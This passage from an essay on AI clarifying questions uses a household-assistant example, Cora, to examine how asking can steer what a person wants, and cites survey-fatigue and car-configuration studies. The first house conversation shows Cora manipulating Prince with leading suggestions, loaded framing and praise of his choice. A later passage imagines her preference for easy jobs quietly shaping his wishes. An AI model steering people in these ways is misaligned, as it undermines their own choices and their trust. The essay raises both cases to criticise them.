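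Clear examples might help with such cases. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle hard cases. He finds the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one overall. Since documents like these state what a company wants, only tests can show how its models actually ask questions.

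### Two conversations about the house

Suppose Prince tells Cora to make the house look nice, and she answers, "It has got a bit cluttered, hasn't it? Shall I do the usual tidy, or did you want something bigger, like repainting?" Prince looks around and says, "I suppose it has. Yes, tidy." Cora tells him that's a good choice and starts tidying. Everything she said may be true, but she suggested the complaint, called one option usual, made the other sound like a lot of trouble, and praised his answer before he could reconsider it.

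In a more careful version, Cora asks, "What did you have in mind?" Prince says he isn't sure, but that the place looks tired. She asks, "Anywhere in particular?" and he says, "The hall, I suppose." She has two ideas and tosses a coin to decide which to mention first. "I could repaint it or tidy it," she says. "Those are my ideas, so tell me if you want neither or have no preference."

Prince says, "Paint, maybe." Cora replies, "Shall I put up two samples for a week before I do anything bigger? I can take them down whenever you like." He agrees. A week later she asks what he would change about the hall, and he says, "The shoes, really. They're everywhere." Cora tells him this differs from what he said last week and asks whether he would like her to tidy, paint, do both or leave the hall as it is. He asks her to tidy.

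Cora's influence remains at several points in the careful version:

- "Anywhere in particular?" turned a vague impression into a complaint about the hall.
- Both jobs were her ideas, so Prince never considered better lighting.
- The coin put paint first, which may be why he chose it.
- The samples made him spend a week looking at his hall, and he may have noticed the shoes only because of them.
- Her last question pressed him to settle a conflict that he might have been happy to leave alone.

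Both conversations end with a tidy hall. In the second, Prince had more chances to change course and could see which ideas were Cora's. That doesn't prove he already wanted a tidy hall before she spoke. Choosing the job also took a week and five questions, though Cora could have finished the job itself in an afternoon.

### When to stop asking

Long rounds of questions make people answer less carefully. Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak found in 2009 that people answered faster, more briefly and more uniformly when questions came late in a web survey. Tired people also rely more on defaults. In a 2010 study by Jonathan Levav and colleagues, customers configuring new cars were more likely to accept defaults later if they met the decisions with the most options first. Changing the order of the decisions altered the average price by about €1,500 per car.

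Cora could increase her influence by being too thorough. If she asks Prince about every room, he may start agreeing with whatever she proposes, and every question gives him another thing to care about. Using all the procedures for every small decision would be a mistake.

Guessing silently avoids these problems, but then Prince may not realize there was a choice. If he comes home to a tidy hall, he can object to how she tidied it, but he may never learn that she also considered painting. Her preference for easy jobs could then guide her for years without his noticing. Guessing silently also changes what he wants, since he will get used to the house as she keeps it.

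What Cora should do depends on how serious a mistake would be. Before she knocks down a wall, she should ask an open question, accept "neither" as an answer and check again on another day. For a job that is cheap and easy to undo, she can act on her best guess and leave a short note explaining what she took him to mean, what else she considered and how to undo the work. The note may influence him slightly, but he can ignore it, and he doesn't have to answer on the spot.
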